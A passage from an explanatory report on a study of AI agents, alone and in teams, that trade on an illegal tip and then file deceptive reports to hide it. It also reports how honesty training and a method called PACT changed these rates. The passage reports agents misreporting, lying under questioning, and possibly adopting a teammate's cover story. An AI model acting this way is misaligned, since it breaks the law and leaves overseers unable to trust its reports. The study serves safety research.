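|---|---|---|---|
| Single agents | 31% | 16% | 6% |
| Teams | 62% | 30% | 15% |
| Teams under "existential pressure", the harshest condition | 87% | 51% | 28% |

When the instructions also stressed ethical conduct, the figure for teams under existential pressure fell from 80% to 3%. The models lost little general ability; the largest drop was 3.2 percentage points, on a mathematics test. PACT did not always work better than the honesty examples alone. In one team of small models that faced a high risk of detection, lies that survived questioning rose from 12% to 14%.

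Much of the drop in deceptive reports came from agents making the illegal trade less often. After the honesty examples, teams traded on the tip in 37% of runs instead of 68%, and filed a deceptive report in 32% instead of 62%. Among teams that made the illegal trade, 86% still misreported it, compared with 91% before. For single agents, this share fell further, from 91% to 79%.

The training carried over to a task the models had not seen, which is encouraging. But that task was a single scripted scenario, and Onyame and colleagues used open models of up to 70 billion parameters, well behind the strongest current systems. A harder test would put one untrained model in a team of trained ones to see whether the trained agents report it or adopt its cover story.
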